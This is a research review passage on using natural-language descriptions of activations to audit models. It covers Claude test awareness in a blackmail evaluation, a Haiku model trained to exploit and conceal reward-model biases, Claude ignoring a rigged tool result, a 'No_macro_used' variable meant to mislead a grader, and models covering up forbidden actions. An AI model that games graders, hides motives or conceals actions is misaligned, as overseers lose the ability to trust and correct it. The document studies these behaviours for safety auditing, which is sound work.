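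Choosing good targets also matters. With 512 target words, most of them absent from any given text, the probes reduced their loss by always predicting "absent", and the model learned nothing useful. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this, but the language-modeling loss then rose by 0.14 to 0.20, a 15 to 22% increase in perplexity.

The probes can check what a verbalizer writes. To test this, Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with whichever false word gives the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that the false word would otherwise have caused, so the score was nearly useless for detecting it. A probe on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51.

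These checks show that a model stores information, but not that it uses it. Changing the activations that held the chosen words had almost no effect on Pythia's behaviour. The words also become harder to read from the activations within a few hundred steps of further training, unless the probes continue to train with the model. RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the chosen set, where the AUROC was 0.66 with it and 0.70 without. Developers would therefore have to decide during training which claims they will later want to check, whereas an NLA is useful mainly because it can mention something nobody thought to look for.

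## Using descriptions of activations to audit models (2026)

Descriptions that are often wrong can still be useful to someone who can check them. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 for unsafe or unwanted behaviour before releasing it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for the causes of some odd results. They searched the descriptions for recurring themes, then looked for evidence from other sources, such as training data or the effect of changing a prompt.

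### Replies in Russian and an ignored tool result

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Claude answered one prompt that mentioned vodka in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused this, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at earlier tokens, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions suggested that Claude took the user for a Russian speaker writing in a second language.

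The team then took five transcripts in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched their descriptions for names of languages. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions long before Claude began to write in it, and other foreign languages rarely appeared, so the NLA was not naming languages at random.

Claude seemed to be inferring the user's language from very slight cues, so the researchers suspected that some prompts in its training data had been translated into English while their responses stayed in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer an English prompt's original language. The team later found data that matched this description. This strongly supports their explanation, although retraining Claude without the faulty pairs would test it more directly.

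In another case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the tool's result, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that answer.

The descriptions alone could not establish this, because the verbalizer might have done the calculation itself. So the team used an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude processed the problem, before the tool had run. Claude's written answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. Since the graph does not involve the verbalizer, it is good evidence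 for where the 491 came from.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The team concluded that Claude noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. This conclusion depends on where a few words appeared in unreliable descriptions, and the attribution graph does not test it.

An auditor might also have guessed both causes without an NLA. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using these two cases and two others from the NLA paper, which three of them had co-written. They described each behaviour without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the NLA paper appeared, and asked each model ten times for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten, and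 for the ignored tool result it was the first guess every time.

The researchers knew the causes when they described the behaviours, which may have made the causes easier to guess. But if a model can list the likely causes this easily, auditors mainly need help choosing between them, and descriptions of activations can only help with that if they are true.

### Measuring whether Claude suspects a test

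Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. If Claude recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Claude sometimes says that it suspects a test, but it could also suspect one without saying so. In one transcript, Claude declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

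To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. An automatic grader then marked the descriptions that referred to a test. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted, because it names a benchmark, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The researchers counted Claude as aware of the test in a transcript if the grader marked at least one of the 50 descriptions.

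The team applied this to seven tests of alignment and nine of capabilities. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

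The researchers chose 5% as the comparison point because the grader marked 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, or 4%. Both marked transcripts were about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so scores just above 5% are weak evidence of a difference from real coding work. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified is much harder to attribute to chance.

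But a low score doesn't show that Claude was unaware it was being tested. On the blackmail test, Claude stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss one remark in a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks did not mention a test.

### Steering as a test of the reader

Nobody can observe whether Claude really suspects a test, so the team changed things that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the measurement changed as expected. In one experiment, they made a steering vector for each layer from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matching control prompt. They added or subtracted these vectors while Claude responded, at a strength of about a tenth of the length of a typical middle-layer activation.

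This uses a forward map to test an inverse map. If the vector represents being tested, adding it should make the verbalizer mention tests more often, and subtracting it should make the verbalizer mention them less often. Both happened on all six evaluations the team tried, including two question-and-answer benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which Claude never said it suspected a test. The team also reanalysed transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit. On three alignment tests where Claude had shown some awareness of being tested, both measured and stated awareness fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more of the vector.

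Subtracting the vector is more informative than adding it. The team added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer might just have described the added vector. The measured awareness that subtraction removes was there without any steering.

The researchers also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. Rewriting the prompts avoids altering the activations directly, but it also removes the benchmark format, which the verbalizer might recognise even if Claude had not thought about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbalizer is less likely to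 make this kind of inference because it receives only one activation at a time.

All these results concern the direction of a change. They show that measured awareness tends to rise when Claude should be more suspicious and fall when it should be less so. They don't show that a score of 20% means that Claude suspects a test 20% of the time. The score depends heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If each description has an independent chance p of mentioning a test, the chance that the grader marks the transcript is

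1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is 5% when p is 0.1%, and 39% when p is 1%. With 100 tokens instead of 50, these would be 10% and 63%. The team calls its rule arbitrary and recommends using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Researchers could also just ask Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that Claude might then notice clues it had missed while responding, and that a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that linear probes might work as well as NLAs here.

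### NLAs and SAEs in an auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs and SAEs on a task with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, and an AI agent had to discover it.

The motive involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. Haiku was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 flaws shared by all reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal this. The agent won if its report went beyond listing Haiku's odd habits and established that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

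The agent was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the earlier research on this model. It could prompt Haiku and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. The NLA and the SAE were trained on the same general text, which did not include the invented documents. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

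In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and ran the NLA over the response. Some of the descriptions, most often at the first token of the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the habits. An SAE starts from random numbers and can learn only concepts that are common enough in its training text. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it began with that model's knowledge of the Oxford study.

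This head start also makes it harder to tell whether the verbalizer mentioned the study because of what the activation contained or from its own memory. For an audit this may not matter, since any information stored in the copy is presumably stored in Haiku too. One result suggests that the activations did contribute. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of Haiku's individual habits but never reward models, and earlier research had also failed to find features for reward model bias in the later layers. If the verbalizer had relied on its own memory, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

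But the team knew which layer to choose only because the earlier research had located the concept there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack this information and could miss the motive by training an NLA at the wrong layer. The previous grading rules had also favoured evidence from training data, so the team extended them to credit evidence from inside the model. This seems reasonable, but the win rates can't be compared with those from earlier versions of the game as a result.

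NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all of the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. Agents that could search only the first stage of the data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA, and having one did not help them. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with all of the data did worse because they assumed that the problem came from the later training and mostly searched there. NLAs mainly helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found in any condition.

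### Predicting the effect of changing a prompt

Activation readers that succeed on models with implanted secrets may not succeed on ordinary ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow finetuning leaves traces that even simple tools can read. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested activation readers on mistakes and odd choices that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

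They built a system called CHIVE to find such behaviours and their causes. It works in four steps.

1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in different ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

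In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining code with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function adds the second input to a random number and returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names evidently caused the mistake.

The test turns these experiments into questions with known answers. A predictor model sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. An edit counts as a true case if it changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and as a false case if the change was at most 15. Some predictors could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 questions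 about Gemma; guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a Qwen model. Neither more queries nor a night of automatic attempts to improve the instructions for each tool helped.

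The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that did not, usually towards predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

Some descriptions were useful. In one case, Gemma had mistaken a quirk of decompiled code for a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The descriptions repeated this idea throughout and never mentioned decompiling. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the explanation and would give it even without the surrounding code.

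In another case, Gemma was asked about streamers' goals on Twitch and looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 edits that had changed Gemma's behaviour and found that the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause for only 3. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of the edits that had no effect. Adding the clues to predictions made from the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly all the useful information in them was already in the conversation.

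The test is a limited guide to real audits. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so a tool that did well would not be directly useful. The behaviours were also fairly simple, whereas Anthropic mostly uses these tools for harder questions, such as whether a model believed it was being tested. CHIVE does not test whether NLAs answer those questions correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues point out, though, that claims about beliefs often imply claims about causes. In their example, finding that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a restriction on its permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it without that belief. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them, and reporting what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

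An example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows why that comparison matters. Claude had used a macro in its code after being told not to, and had also added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to true. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead the grader. Someone who read only the code would probably suspect the same, so it is hard to tell how much the NLA added.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

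In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

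One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. CHIVE suggests that current activation readers are poor at identifying what led to the decision.
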